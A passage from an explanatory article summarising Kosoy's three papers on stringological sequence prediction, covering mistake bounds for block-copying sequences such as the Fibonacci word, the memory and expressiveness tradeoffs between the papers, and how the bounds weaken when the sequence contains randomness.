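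The proof resembles the argument for short hypotheses, but the voters are now positions in the sequence. A block begins with fewer than $n$ voters in a sequence of length $n$, and every mistake eliminates at least half of them. The position from which the block really was copied survives to the end. With one more possible mistake on the block's first symbol, a sequence of $m$ blocks causes at most

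$$m\,(1+\log_2 n)$$

mistakes. A sequence never has more blocks than its straight-line program has parts, so for the 268 million symbols of the Fibonacci word the limit is about 2,300.

The voters are few enough to count quickly. The predictor stores only the list of blocks and counts the votes with a compressed index, without writing out the whole past. For a sequence like the Fibonacci word, memory and time per prediction grow only as a power of $\log n$. Solomonoff's predictor covers far more sequences but is uncomputable.

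Kosoy's next paper, *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), extends the approach to patterns among evenly spaced symbols. A description in the new language is a set of equations, each of which either gives a single symbol or states that one evenly spaced series of symbols equals another. A polynomial-time predictor makes a number of mistakes proportional to the size of the description times $\log n$, but has no useful limit on its memory. The third paper, *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026), restricts the language so that both the number of mistakes and the memory grow almost in proportion to the complexity of the sequence. Kosoy leaves open whether efficient prediction requires this loss of expressiveness.

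All three papers assume the sequence contains no randomness. If one percent of the symbols in a repetitive sequence of 268 million symbols were random errors, and each error added only one block, the first paper's limit on mistakes would rise to about 78 million, or 29 percent of the sequence. Kosoy had not tried the first predictor on text when she announced it, and she expects any decent text predictor to need hypotheses that include chance. The predictors also choose no actions and receive no rewards, although she sees no obstacle in principle to extending the method to both random processes and agents.
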